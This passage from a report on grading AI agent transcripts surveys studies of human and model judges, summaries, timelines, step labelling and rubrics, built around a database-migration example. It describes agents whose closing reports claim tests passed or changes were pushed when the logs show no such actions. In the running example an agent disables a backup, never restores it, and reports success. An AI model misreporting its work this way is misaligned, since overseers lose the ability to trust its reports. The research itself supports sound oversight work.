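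### Pass or fail, a scale, or a choice between two runs

A pass-or-fail verdict leads directly to a decision, but it treats a near miss the same as a complete failure. The maintainers in METR's March study also rated how close each change was to being acceptable, from 0 to 100%. The human-written changes averaged about 90%, and about 85% of them scored at least 80%, although the maintainers had accepted only 68% of them. Many of the rejected changes must therefore have been nearly good enough. When METR counted a rating of 80% as a pass, the models' scores were still only about half their test scores. Using ratings instead of verdicts made little difference to the general conclusion, but it would have changed the grades of individual pieces of work.

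A scale needs a description of each level, or two judges may give the same run different scores, such as 70 and 85, even when they agree about its quality. Sun and colleagues used three levels for efficiency: 1 for a path close to an expert's, 0.5 for visible redundancy or minor trial and error, and 0 for a path that consisted mainly of repetition, failed attempts or long detours. The published agreement figures cover only the verdicts on success, so it is unclear how consistently people applied these levels. To use a scale to accept or reject runs, somebody also has to choose the lowest acceptable rating.

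The judge can instead choose the better of two runs. Neither METR nor the two benchmark projects asked people to do this, so the case for it here is based on reasoning rather than results. A choice suits a company that is deciding between two agents, and the judge doesn't have to set a standard. But the judge has to read two transcripts without mixing them up, and comparing every pair among ten runs takes 45 choices. The better run may also be unacceptable. If both agents leave the backup off, the judge may prefer the one that finished sooner, and the company would still have an unprotected database. The judge should at least be able to answer that neither run is good enough.

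### Faults between steps, and faults without an address

A judge who has the whole transcript can fail the database run because of how steps 12 and 47 combine, even if nobody listed backups as a criterion. The judge can also forgive an error that the agent later corrected, such as opening the wrong menu at step 20 before opening the right one at step 21.

A bare "fail", on the other hand, does not show where the run went wrong or why. Sun and colleagues tried to recover some of this by having annotators tag each failed run with one or more kinds of error:

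- **Reasoning and planning:** the agent saw the screen correctly but planned badly.
- **Action:** it had the right plan but clicked or typed the wrong thing.
- **Perception:** it misread the screen.
- **Memory:** it lost or contradicted something it had learned earlier.

Annotators applied the reasoning-and-planning tag to 86% of the failed runs, so it does little to distinguish one failure from another. It also doesn't identify the step where a run went wrong.

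In METR's March study, the reasons maintainers gave were more informative than the acceptance rates. The share of acceptable changes barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4. But many of the newer model's failures were working code of poor quality, whereas the older model's code had failed the tests. The acceptance rates alone don't show most of that improvement.

The company with the database needs the reason for the grade more urgently than the grade itself. If it sees only "fail", it might run the whole migration again, when it first needs to turn the backup job back on.

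## Summaries, timelines and checklists that help a judge read

A judge who can't read a whole transcript closely has to decide which parts to read. A summary of the database run might read, "Copied nine tables, checked the copies, deleted the originals, confirmed that the application works." The judge then has four things to remember instead of 60 steps, but the summary omits the paused backup. A longer summary might include the pause. But a summary with every detail would be as long as the transcript, so whoever writes it has to guess which details will matter.

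### What agents leave out of their own reports

The easiest summary to get is the agent's own closing report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these reports with the logs of coding sessions in which developers used agents on their own projects. In the 5,115 sessions that had both, the report referred to an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions.

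That sounds worse than it is, because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Such a report can't score above 7%, even if one claim, such as "copied all nine tables", fairly covers many actions. Reports were only about 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. A thin report is therefore normal and only weak evidence that the run went badly.

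The content of the claims is more worrying. About a third described outcomes, such as passing tests, and some of these had no evidence to support them. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files without running them. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained no push command. These examples come from 99 claims that the researchers checked by hand. They chose the claims to cover different kinds of verdict, so the sample can't show how common the problem is.

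When an agent had followed its original plan, the report tended to match what it had done, but the further the agent had strayed, the more the report resembled the plan instead. The measure is coarse, since it compares only the order of broad types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. But this tendency would hide the fault in the database run. If the plan was to copy, check and delete, then the agent improvised when it paused the backup, and a report that followed the plan would leave out the pause.

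In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who regularly work with coding agents. The interviewees questioned the reliability of agent-written summaries and preferred displays based on actions they could verify.

### How well people find an agent's errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better displays help people find errors. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents. All three studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code. Its standard display shows the plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

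In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could step in while it worked. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save at the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. The most common fault, which happened six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer.

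The 10 wrong answers don't measure how often people miss errors, because the agent made the errors and participants had to correct them as well as notice them, while running three tasks at once. The other two tasks went better, with one of nine attempts failing for ordering a pizza and five of ten for collecting tuna recipes. In the failed pizza order, the participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

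In the second study, participants were given finished runs and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand, and participants could always read the full transcript too.

| Summary | What it contained | Correct judgements when the agent's answer was wrong | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main actions in order | 39% | 6.5 minutes |
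| Citations | A short written justification with links to screenshots | 52% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | The requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made | 65% | 8.7 minutes |

These percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so a few answers could change the ranking. Each kind of summary was also tested on its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a correct answer, and the flowchart may have had harder tasks. Participants with the specification went back to the full transcript eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. Some of the specification's advantage may therefore have come from the transcript.

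The third study made a fairer comparison. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished tasks, four with the standard transcript and four with a new display. The new display listed requirements and assumptions, marked whether the agent had met each requirement, and linked both to highlighted text and screenshots in the transcript. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants' accuracy was 73% with the standard transcript and 77% with the new display.

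The averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report make it possible to work out the counts behind these figures:

| | Standard transcript | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers that participants accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after missing a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

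The new display did not help participants catch more wrong answers. The whole difference in accuracy comes from two correct answers that participants rejected when they had the standard transcript. With the new display, they caught errors about 40 seconds faster, but they were more confident when they missed one.

With so few judgements, these differences are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the interval for the rise in confidence only just excludes it. Participants could also use the web, and many did the task themselves to check the answer, which may have narrowed the gap between the displays. Someone judging the database run couldn't check it by redoing the migration.

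### Plausible plans and unreliable ticks

Participants in the second study who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical". A sensible plan for the aquarium task is to find the daily prices, find the price of the passes, multiply and subtract, and it is just as sensible if the agent guesses one of the prices. A reader who sees only "find the daily prices" can't tell whether the agent looked them up or guessed, and a flowchart shows mostly steps of this kind.

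Reading the process did help when the plan had a gap. One task required a review by someone with a child, and a participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether the reviewer had one. Missing steps can be easier to spot in an outline than badly executed steps. A database administrator might therefore catch the missing backup from a flowchart if it included the pause at step 12, but whoever drew the flowchart might well have left out such a minor step.

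In the third study, participants often checked whatever was easiest to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. The aquarium answer can be wrong even if its arithmetic is correct, because one of the prices may be a guess.

The researchers added the marks beside the requirements by hand, but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met got a green tick. The researchers suspect that these ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence, although they didn't test the ticks separately from the rest of the display.

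Such a tick only repeats the agent's claim. A judge who reads the claim in the transcript and then sees the tick may think two sources agree when there is only one. Basing ticks on what the computer returned would be better. In the database run, the comparison of row counts at step 46 supports a tick beside "copies complete". A tick beside "backup running" would need a query to the backup job, which the agent never made.

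The list of assumptions also shows readers where the agent made a choice. In the aquarium task, for example, the agent assumed that the family didn't live in Washington State, where residents could get different prices. Participants in the second study praised these lists, and two of them used the assumptions to find errors. In the database run, an entry such as "the backup can stay off during the copy" would prompt a judge to ask when the agent turned the backup on again.

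Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. One ranked the specification first because it showed this, whereas the other summaries gave more confidence than the evidence justified.

### A timeline that links to the record

In October 2026, Pilditch and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published Transect, a software package that turns a transcript into a timeline. Each position on the timeline is one output of the main agent. Some of the timeline's layers come directly from the record, such as messages from the human operator, launches of sub-agents and the number of tokens used. Others contain labels written by a language model, such as "debugging" or "writing up". A reader who doubts a label can follow it back to the part of the transcript it describes.

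Pilditch and colleagues applied Transect to the 13-million-token research run. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times, choosing from ten research activities or "other". It gave the same label all five times for 82% of the outputs. The timeline has a strip that gets darker where the labels disagree, so a reader can see which labels to treat with caution.

Only two of the 580 outputs were labelled "hypothesising". A reader can see this quickly in the timeline, but would have to read all 580 outputs to find it in the raw transcript. The researchers mention two possible explanations. The agent may have rarely come up with new ideas, or the model may have missed ideas in outputs that were mainly about something else, since each output could have only one label. A reviewer who wants to decide between these explanations can start by looking for hypotheses in the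 56 outputs labelled "reflecting".

The labels are less helpful when a fault involves steps that are far apart. The model labelled each output after reading it with at most three outputs before and three after. In the database run, it would have seen steps 9 to 15 when labelling step 12, and steps 44 to 50 when labelling step 47. The labels "preparation" and "clean-up" would both be accurate, but neither would suggest a problem.

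Transect lets users add their own scanners, which are small programs that extract or classify information. A scanner that listed every service the agent stopped or started would show a stop at step 12 and no later start. Someone would have to think of writing this scanner, but could then reuse it on every future migration.

The labels for sub-agents need particular care because they describe what the main agent asked each sub-agent to do, which may differ from what the sub-agent did. Sub-agents produced most of the tokens in the research run, so a judge who relied on these labels would accept most of the work without checking it.

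The case study shows what a reviewer can do with Transect, but it doesn't test whether reviewers judge runs more accurately or quickly with it. It also doesn't compare the model's labels with human labels. Yan and colleagues tested a related tool, an interactive display of a coding agent's steps, and report that users understood the runs and diagnosed errors better with it than with conventional logs. This need not conflict with the Magentic-UI result, because Magentic-UI's standard display already had summaries and linked screenshots.

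### Errors flagged by model judges

A model judge can also mark the steps it thinks are wrong, so a person has less to search through. Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Counsel*, tested how often such flags are right. Model judges examined runs of customer-service and data-science agents one step at a time. Three professional data scientists, each with over ten years of experience, then reviewed the 1,131 flags the judges had raised in 225 transcripts. The reviewers had the full transcript, with the model's criticisms beside it.

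| Model judge | Flags | Right place, sound reason | Right place, poor reason | No error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3 | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

Overall, the reviewers rejected 287 flags, or about a quarter. Each of these took up a reviewer's time without revealing an error. Qwen3 raised the fewest false alarms, but reviewers accepted the location of only 216 of its flags, compared with 362 for GPT-OSS-120B at high effort. A grader who picks the judge with the lowest rate of false alarms may therefore miss more errors.

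Reviewing a customer-service transcript took about 20 minutes, and a data-science one about 30. Pisupati and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about two hours to annotate a run from a software-engineering benchmark. But that estimate is for different runs, and nobody reviewed the *Counsel* transcripts without flags, so it is unclear how much time the flags saved.

The reviewers also saw only transcripts with at least one flag, and didn't have to look for errors that the models had missed. This made the work manageable, but *Counsel* therefore can't show how many errors went unflagged. A grader who works this way in effect accepts the model's judgment that the unflagged steps are correct.

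*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for missed errors. Its dataset, Trajel, contains 225 transcripts of agents that monitor and maintain industrial equipment. A model judge and human reviewers both looked for hallucinations, meaning claims or actions with no basis in the task or the evidence. The reviewers spent about 8 to 12 minutes going through each transcript step by step.

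The model flagged 177 of the 224 transcripts with complete labels. Reviewers found no hallucination in 36 of the flagged transcripts, so about one flag in five was a false alarm. The model missed 12 (8%) of the 153 transcripts in which reviewers found a hallucination.

It did much worse on some types of hallucination. Reviewers found 17 transcripts in which the agent referred to something absent from the earlier record, and the model failed to identify this type in 14. They found 21 in which the agent's reasoning didn't follow from its premises, and the model failed to identify this type in 17. The numbers are small, and human reviewers may also disagree about such cases. But human judges most need help with these faults, because finding either type usually requires comparing one step with another, as in the database run.

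### Judging before seeing the flags

The comparison in Trajel is fair only if the reviewers judged the transcripts independently of the model. Badave and colleagues describe the review as blind, to prevent anchoring, the tendency of a first suggestion to pull later judgements toward it. But the review was not blind, because the file for each transcript included the model's evaluation, which reviewers were told to ignore at first. A reviewer who glanced at the evaluation might have been more likely to confirm what the model had flagged and to overlook what it had missed. Both effects would make the model look better, so its true miss rate may be higher than 8%.

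The reviewers in *Counsel* had to read each flag to judge it. Three of them independently reviewed the same 15 transcripts and agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78. But all three read the same flags and the same arguments for them, so a persuasive argument could have misled all three and still produced high agreement.

Neither study measures anchoring. The closest evidence here is the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which the marked-up display made people more confident in the errors they missed. But the display changed several things at once, so the marks may not have been the cause. A direct test would use transcripts with known faults, where the model had missed some faults and raised some false flags, and show the flags to a random half of the judges. If the flags anchor people, the judges who see them should accept more false flags and miss more unflagged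 faults.

A grader can reduce the risk by reading the transcript first, writing down a provisional verdict with reasons, and only then opening the flags. Keeping both verdicts shows what the flags changed. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly hid the model's verdicts from the person who checked their 99 claims. That person found support in the log for 36% of the claims, while the model had found support for 67%. The two disagreed on 44 claims, and in 37 of those the model had given the agent credit that the log didn't justify. If the person had seen the model's verdicts first, some of those disagreements might never have been found.

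A judge can't read the whole transcript first when it runs to millions of words, but can still pick a few unflagged stretches at random and read them closely. If these contain serious faults, the judge has good reason to suspect that the model missed others elsewhere.

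## Grading a run step by step or subgoal by subgoal

Reading a few random stretches that a model judge didn't flag can show that it missed something, but not everything it missed. Having a person label every step is more thorough, but it takes many hours, and how well two people agree depends heavily on what they are asked to judge.

Large-scale human labelling of steps began in mathematics. PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released in 2023, contains 800,000 human labels for single steps in solutions written by a language model. A label of −1 meant the step was wrong, and 0 meant it was not wrong but made no progress. One solution claimed that 200,000 equals 2⁹ × 5⁴, which is 320,000, and a labeller could mark that as wrong without reading any other line. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes such labels as high-quality but slow and costly to collect. Later projects often estimated the labels instead.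 A model finishes the solution many times from a given step, and the step counts as reliable if the final answers are often correct.

An agent's steps are harder to call right or wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers therefore have to estimate whether a single action was correct from how the run turns out. For example, whether pausing the backup at step 12 of the database run was a mistake depends on what the agent did afterwards. Wang and colleagues drew on PRM800K when they designed OSWorld-Pro, but because a computer task usually has several valid routes, their annotators recorded which subgoal each step served and whether the step brought that subgoal closer.

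### Labelling a run in OSWorld-Pro

Annotators first rate how clear, specific and safe the task is, from 1 to 5, and continue only if it scores 5. A goal that is clear apart from some minor high-level phrasing scores 4, so they skip it.

Next the annotators correct a list of subgoals that a language model has drafted. Every subgoal has to contribute to the goal without overlapping the others, and together they have to cover the whole goal. They also have to form a sequence in which each subgoal depends on the one before. In an example from the guidelines, the agent has to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, give the slide a title and save the file under a new name. If annotators can't order the subgoals this way, they skip the task.

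They then give every step four labels in a fixed order. In one of the published examples, the agent has to produce a spreadsheet, a report and a slide presentation for a quarterly business review, which comes to 13 subgoals. At step 1 it sees its home directory and double-clicks the folder where the files belong. The annotator labelled this step as follows:

| Label | What the annotator decides | Answer for step 1 |
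|---|---|---|
| Target | Which subgoal is the agent working toward? | Subgoal 1, create the spreadsheet |
| Feasibility | Can the agent complete that subgoal in this environment? | Yes |
| Progress | Did the step visibly advance it? | Yes |
| Completion | Did the step complete it for the first time? | No |

The order matters because each answer limits the next. If a step serves no subgoal, the other three labels are all "no". If the subgoal is not feasible, perhaps because a file is missing or a menu lacks the option the task needs, the step can't count as progress or completion. Checking earlier work normally counts as progress only if it reveals a problem that changes what the agent should do next.

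A reviewer then labels the same run without seeing the annotator's work. Wang and colleagues had originally wanted reviewers to comment on the annotator's labels over several rounds. But annotators spent 5 to 20 hours on a task, and reviewers could point out particular faults precisely but struggled to give complete feedback on so much material. Labelling the run themselves made reviewers go through every step. Once they finish, the software shows them the annotator's labels and highlights the differences. If a reviewer disagrees with the annotator on more than 5% of the steps, the task goes back for rework.

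The blind pass also produces a second, independent set of labels, which the researchers used to measure agreement. If reviewers had started from the annotator's labels, high agreement might only have shown that they were reluctant to change them.

### What the labels cost and how well people agreed

OSWorld-Pro covers 305 tasks and contains 67,264 labels, which works out to four for each of about 16,800 steps. Annotating and reviewing them took 25 people more than 5,000 hours, or over 16 hours per run and about 18 minutes per step. The whole-run verdicts in *OSReward* took about 43 minutes per run, even though three people judged each one.

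In return, the labels were very consistent:

| Label | Cohen's kappa | Steps labelled "yes" | Estimated disagreements in a 55-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.987 | – | – |
| Feasibility | 0.847 | 85% | 2 |
| Progress | 0.869 | 60% | 3 or 4 |
| Completion | 0.940 | 11% | fewer than 1 |

The last column is an estimate from the two before it, and assumes that annotators and reviewers said "yes" equally often.

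Agreement on the target was highest, partly because the guidelines allow a step to target only the previous step's subgoal or the next one in the list. A judge therefore mainly has to notice when the agent moves on. Completion is also fairly easy to judge, since it depends on whether the file exists under its new name.

Feasibility and progress require more interpretation. An option that seems to be missing may be in a submenu that the agent hasn't opened. Wang and colleagues accept that a judge could reasonably answer either way on progress if the agent adds a function to a program and introduces a bug at the same time. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the human labels, the best model judge scored 62 for feasibility and 75 for progress, while the reviewers scored 92 and 94. On the other two labels, it came within about three points of the reviewers.

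Progress would probably be even harder to judge if annotators did not have to look for a visible change. *PRO-Step* (2026) reports two audits of a language model's labels for steps in which another model searched for information and reasoned about it. In one, the research team labelled 50 runs by hand and agreed with the model on 84% of steps. In the other, by a more advanced model, kappa was 0.82 for final answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for whether a piece of reasoning added "new useful information". These kappas measure agreement between models, so they only hint at how well people would agree.

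OSWorld-Pro's kappas also depend on how Wang and colleagues chose the tasks and annotators. They kept only clear tasks with sequential subgoals. The annotators had at least six months' experience of similar work, had passed tests, and saw the whole run. Graders with vague instructions and little time should expect less agreement.

Few graders can spend 16 hours on a run. The practitioner guide *How do I evaluate agentic workflows?* on hamel.dev recommends that graders first decide whether the agent met the user's goal and note the earliest failure that led to any others. They then examine individual steps only in the kinds of work that fail most often. The guide also suggests counting, across many runs, which milestone the agent last reached and where it first failed. In its example, 12 failures occurred between writing a database query and running it, and two at another point, so the query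 is the place to look first.

### Naming the step that caused a failure

Annotators for *LongRCA Bench* read failed runs from tasks such as software repair, travel planning and web browsing, and identified the step that was the root cause. The benchmark defines this as the earliest step that introduced a decisive error which was relevant to the failure and which the agent had not repaired by the end. The annotators, 22 graduate students in computer science, knew the outcome, had the whole history, and could use factual summaries written by a model to navigate it. They typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on a run.

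More than one person gave an answer for 294 of the runs, which makes 310 pairs of answers. The two answers named exactly the same step in 40.3% of pairs, whereas two people choosing at random from 156 steps, the average length of a run, would match less than 1% of the time. When the answers differed, they were usually far apart. Only 31 of the 185 differing pairs were within five steps of each other, and 38.1% of all pairs were more than 20 steps apart.

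Most of these runs involved several agents with separate roles, and annotators also named the role they held responsible. Two annotators who blamed the same role chose the same step 59% of the time, but when they blamed different roles, their chosen steps were a median of 42 steps apart. Annotators who disagreed about the role often seem to have had different explanations of the failure, rather than just placing the same explanation at slightly different steps.

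A travel-planning run of 223 steps shows how this can happen. The agent had to plan a three-day trip for no more than $1,200. A search at step 72 returned nightly prices for lodging, and at steps 73 to 77 the agent recorded five of them as totals for two nights. A verifier later made the same mistake and approved the budget. A manager agent corrected a different sum in the budget but left the lodging price unchanged. At the true price, flights and lodging alone came to $1,230.

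The official answer is step 73, where the agent first misread a price. A judge could also argue for step 74, which records the property the agent eventually chose, or for the later check that should have caught the mistake. The benchmark's rules exclude the check, because failing to notice an error is not the same as introducing it. The search results did not state that the prices were per night, so a judge had to know the task's pricing rule to see the mistake at step 73.

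### Why people agree less about causes

A judge can usually tell whether a click created a new slide by comparing the screen before and after the click. To find which step caused a failure, the judge has to consider the whole run and check whether each candidate step affected the result, whether the agent repaired it later, and whether an earlier step was to blame. This difference is probably the main reason agreement was so much lower in *LongRCA Bench*.

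Nobody has tested this by asking the same people both questions about the same runs, and the two projects differ in other ways. The runs in *LongRCA Bench* were almost three times as long on average, and its annotators had no list of subgoals to work from. They also spent minutes on each run, while OSWorld-Pro's annotators spent hours, so more time might have closed much of the gap.

The figures also measure different things, since OSWorld-Pro's kappas describe agreement on single steps and *LongRCA Bench* requires one answer per run. Even with a kappa of 0.94 on completion, two people would disagree about 0.6 times in an average run. If these disagreements fell at random, the two people would give identical completion labels to only about half of the runs. The two projects' results therefore look closer together than they do when 0.94 is compared directly with 40.3%.

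Practice may also help annotators agree. When annotators for *LongRCA Bench* calibrated on 100 runs, only 24.7% of pairs named the same step. The researchers then refined how annotators navigated long histories and recorded evidence, but kept the same definition of a root cause. The later runs may also have been easier.

*Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports much higher agreement on such questions. Two people examined each of 1,184 failed runs to identify, among other things, where the chain of errors began and what caused it. Kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels. But Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted every label, with supporting evidence, before the annotators started, which may have raised their agreement, as with the flags in *Counsel*. The runs were also short, averaging 42 steps. The study shows that people can agree about causes under some conditions,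 but not whether they would have agreed without the drafts.

Judges can also follow a set route through the transcript, which gives them a common starting point. Annotators for *CodeTracer* (2026) start from the failed test and find the step that produced the error. They then ask which earlier decision led to that step, and continue backwards until they find no earlier error. They have a reference solution and can use the software environment, so they don't have to rely on the agent's account.

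### Where to cut and how much to show

All these methods depend on what counts as a step, which has no standard definition. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, attribute part of the uncertainty to annotation software, which labels text but doesn't represent steps, tool calls or tasks that one agent hands to another. In the travel-planning run, a single agent output became five steps in the log. In OSWorld-Pro, by contrast, an agent can combine several mouse and keyboard actions in one step. Counts of good and bad steps are therefore not very comparable across systems.

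Researchers can divide a run into units smaller than a step. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) label passages within each turn by what the agent is doing, such as planning or evaluating. Narrower categories may reduce agreement between coders. When two of the researchers independently coded the same 20 sentences, kappa was 0.87 for ten broad kinds of action and 0.72 for 46 narrower ones. The sample was very small, though, and the sentences came from research papers about agents rather than from transcripts.

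A judge can also grade longer stretches of a run. For *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026), a toolkit for assessing robots, annotators watch a video of the whole run, then divide it into intervals in which the robot moves toward its goal or away from it. A judge of the database run could similarly treat the copying at steps 13 to 45 as one interval, instead of giving 33 steps the same label. But a long interval can hide a small, important action. If the agent had paused the backup halfway through the copying, the label "progress" would have covered that too. A sensible compromise is to group routine steps but separately label any step that changes a setting or deletes something.

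The judge also needs enough context. In the robot study, seeing the whole run helped annotators distinguish a real setback from a brief wobble. OSWorld-Pro's annotators also worked through entire runs, so its kappas aren't evidence about judges who see only one part.

However, more context changes the question being judged. A judge who has read only as far as step 12 can decide whether pausing the backup was reasonable at the time, but has to read to the end to decide what it led to. The labelling instructions for *VersaPRM* (2025), which covers written reasoning, follow the first approach, so a logical step can be good even if it turns out to lead in the wrong direction. Someone who knows that a run ended badly may find this hard to accept. To get both answers, a judge can label each step on a first reading and add corrections on a second, keeping the original labels.

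### First errors, repaired errors and wasted steps

Some labelling schemes stop at the first error. Annotators for *AutoPRM* (2024) look for the first step in a solution that is wrong, or that must be revised before the solver can reach the correct answer. They count the steps before it as correct and the steps after it as incorrect. Labellers in the second phase of PRM800K also stopped once they found an error. This makes sense for mathematics, where later steps usually build on the mistake.

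Counting every step after the first error as incorrect works badly for long agent runs. If step 12 is the first error in the database run, the 48 steps after it all count as incorrect, including the careful comparison of row counts at step 46. Stopping at the first error doesn't save any reading either, because step 12 becomes an error only when the agent later forgets the backup, and the judge has to keep reading to find that out.

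Agents also correct many of their own mistakes. Gao and colleagues observe that agents in long runs more often fail and recover several times than succeed or fail cleanly. The root-cause rule in *LongRCA Bench* therefore ignores any error that the agent repaired before the end. A judge who uses this rule has to check that the repair fixed the actual error. In the travel-planning run, the manager agent's correction could easily look like a fix for the budget.

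Ignoring repaired errors is reasonable for explaining why a run failed. It is less suitable for deciding whether to trust an agent with a live system, because an error can do damage before the agent repairs it. In the version of the database run where the agent restores the backup at step 59, the root-cause rule would ignore the error at step 12, although the company's data had been unprotected for twelve steps. A judge can keep this information by recording the steps where an error began and where the agent repaired it.

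Steps that are useless but harmless need their own label. *VersaPRM* labels steps "good", "OK" or "bad", where "OK" means correct but redundant. *CodeTracer* marks redundant steps, such as rereading a file for no reason, even in successful runs. Such steps can take up a large part of a run. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on irrelevant actions.

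In OSWorld-Pro, redundant steps and harmful steps both get "no" for progress, and checks that find nothing wrong usually do too. The comparison of row counts at step 46 would get the same label as a stray click, unless checking the copies is a subgoal. A low share of steps with progress could therefore mean that the agent was clumsy or that it was careful. Anyone grading for safety would need a separate label for harm.

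Graders also need a rule for doubtful steps. *CodeTracer* tells annotators to mark an ambiguous step as incorrect and add a note, and *VersaPRM* treats a step as bad if verifying it would take extensive effort. Rules like these should make labels more uniform, but they also make them harsher. The *VersaPRM* rule could mark a lot of good steps as bad in a technical transcript, where many steps are hard for an outsider to verify.

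### The database run, step by step

Suppose an annotator divides the database task into four subgoals: copy the tables, check the copies, delete the old tables, and get the application running on the new server. Under OSWorld-Pro's rules, the labels might be these:

| Step | Action | Target | Feasible | Progress | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Switch off the backup job | Copy the tables | Yes | Yes | No |
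| 13 | Copy the customer table | Copy the tables | Yes | Yes | No |
| 46 | Compare row counts | Check the copies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 47 | Delete the old tables | Delete the old tables | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 60 | Report success | Run the application | Yes | No | No |

Step 60 makes no progress only because the application was already running. Switching off the backup even counts as progress, because it allowed the copying to go ahead. A second judge would probably choose mostly the same labels. The agent has completed all four subgoals by the end, so grading by completed subgoals would give the run full marks.

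Adding "a backup job is running" to the list would expose the fault, but this subgoal fits poorly with OSWorld-Pro's rules. The company's brief doesn't mention backups, so an annotator might remove the subgoal as outside the task. The subgoal also doesn't fit a strict sequence, since the agent can delete the old tables whether or not a backup is running. By keeping only sequential subgoals, Wang and colleagues probably left out many tasks in which an agent can skip a precaution and still finish.

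Two judges who both understand the problem might still name different steps as the root cause, 12 and 47, which would put them as far apart as many of the pairs in *LongRCA Bench*. Working backwards from "no backup is running" leads to step 12, where the agent paused the backup, but pausing it was reasonable. The mistake was never turning it back on, and that omission doesn't appear in any step.

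It is easier to record this kind of mistake by tracking conditions instead of actions. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) does this for agents that use websites. After every step, the method checks which of the task's subgoals currently hold:

progress after step *t* = subgoals that hold after step *t* / all subgoals

change at step *t* = progress after step *t* − progress after step *t* − 1

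The change is negative when the agent undoes something, for example by overwriting a correct entry in a form. In OSWorld-Pro, by contrast, annotators mark completion once, at the step where the agent first achieves the subgoal in its final attempt.

Suppose the judge of the database run adds "a backup job is running" as a fifth condition. It holds at the start, so progress begins at 1/5. Progress falls to zero at step 12, when the job stops, and reaches only 4/5 by step 60. If the agent restarts the job at step 59, progress ends at 5/5, but the record still shows that the condition didn't hold from step 12 to step 58. The judge doesn't have to decide which step was to blame, but does have to think of the condition before starting.

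## Grading a run criterion by criterion

With a rubric, one author decides what every judge checks, usually before anyone reads a run. The judges then look for the same things and can compare their answers, but if the author overlooks something, the omission affects every grade.

### Writing the criteria

The author first asks what must be true for the client to accept the work. The brief for the database run names two results, a working database on the new server and free space on the old one. But clients leave out much of what they take for granted, so the author also needs to know what usually goes wrong in such work. *Can AI grade your essays?* (Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses ten criteria for school essays, drawn from feedback that teachers had given on similar essays. An author who grades agents could draw criteria from reviewers' comments on earlier runs in the same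 way.

Each criterion should name something a judge can observe. Two judges may disagree about whether an agent "handled the data carefully", but both can check whether it compared row counts before it deleted anything. A criterion that is too exact, such as one that requires a particular copying command, would fail an agent that copied the data correctly by another method.

A criterion should also test only one thing. One of the school-essay criteria reads "The headline creates suspense and is appropriately chosen", which leaves a marker unsure how to score a suspenseful headline on the wrong subject. Criteria should not overlap either. If one requires every row to be copied and another requires that no customer data is missing, the agent loses points twice for a single lost table.

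Omissions are harder to find. Aich and colleagues borrow a measure called the content validity ratio, for which a panel of experts votes on whether each criterion is essential:

ratio = (votes for "essential" − half the panel) / half the panel

If four out of five experts call a criterion essential, the ratio is (4 − 2.5) / 2.5, or 0.6. Aich and colleagues damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in known ways. Removing criteria left the average ratio roughly unchanged, because a panel votes only on the criteria it is shown. A better way to find missing criteria is to show experts only the task, ask what they would want to know about a run, and compare their lists with the rubric. The rubric's author can also try to invent a bad run that would satisfy every criterion.

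Finally, the rubric's author sets weights. In 10 of the 48 rubrics that Aich and colleagues checked for this, the less essential criteria tended to carry more weight. A panel of five expert roles, all played by a language model, judged how essential the criteria were, so these are cases where a model disagreed with human experts, and the model may sometimes have been wrong. The author can check the weights without a panel by working out what a run would score if it failed only the most important criterion.

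Asking a model to review the whole rubric is less helpful. Aich and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of eight flaws and asked which one, if any, each rubric had. It answered correctly 56.7% of the time, but it recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. Some of those may have had real flaws, but an author who asks a model for a flaw will probably get one even if the rubric is sound.

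### A rubric that misses the backup

Here is a short rubric for the database task, with the marks that the run would receive:

| Criterion | Points | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every table on the new server has as many rows as the original | 35 | Row counts at step 46 | Pass |
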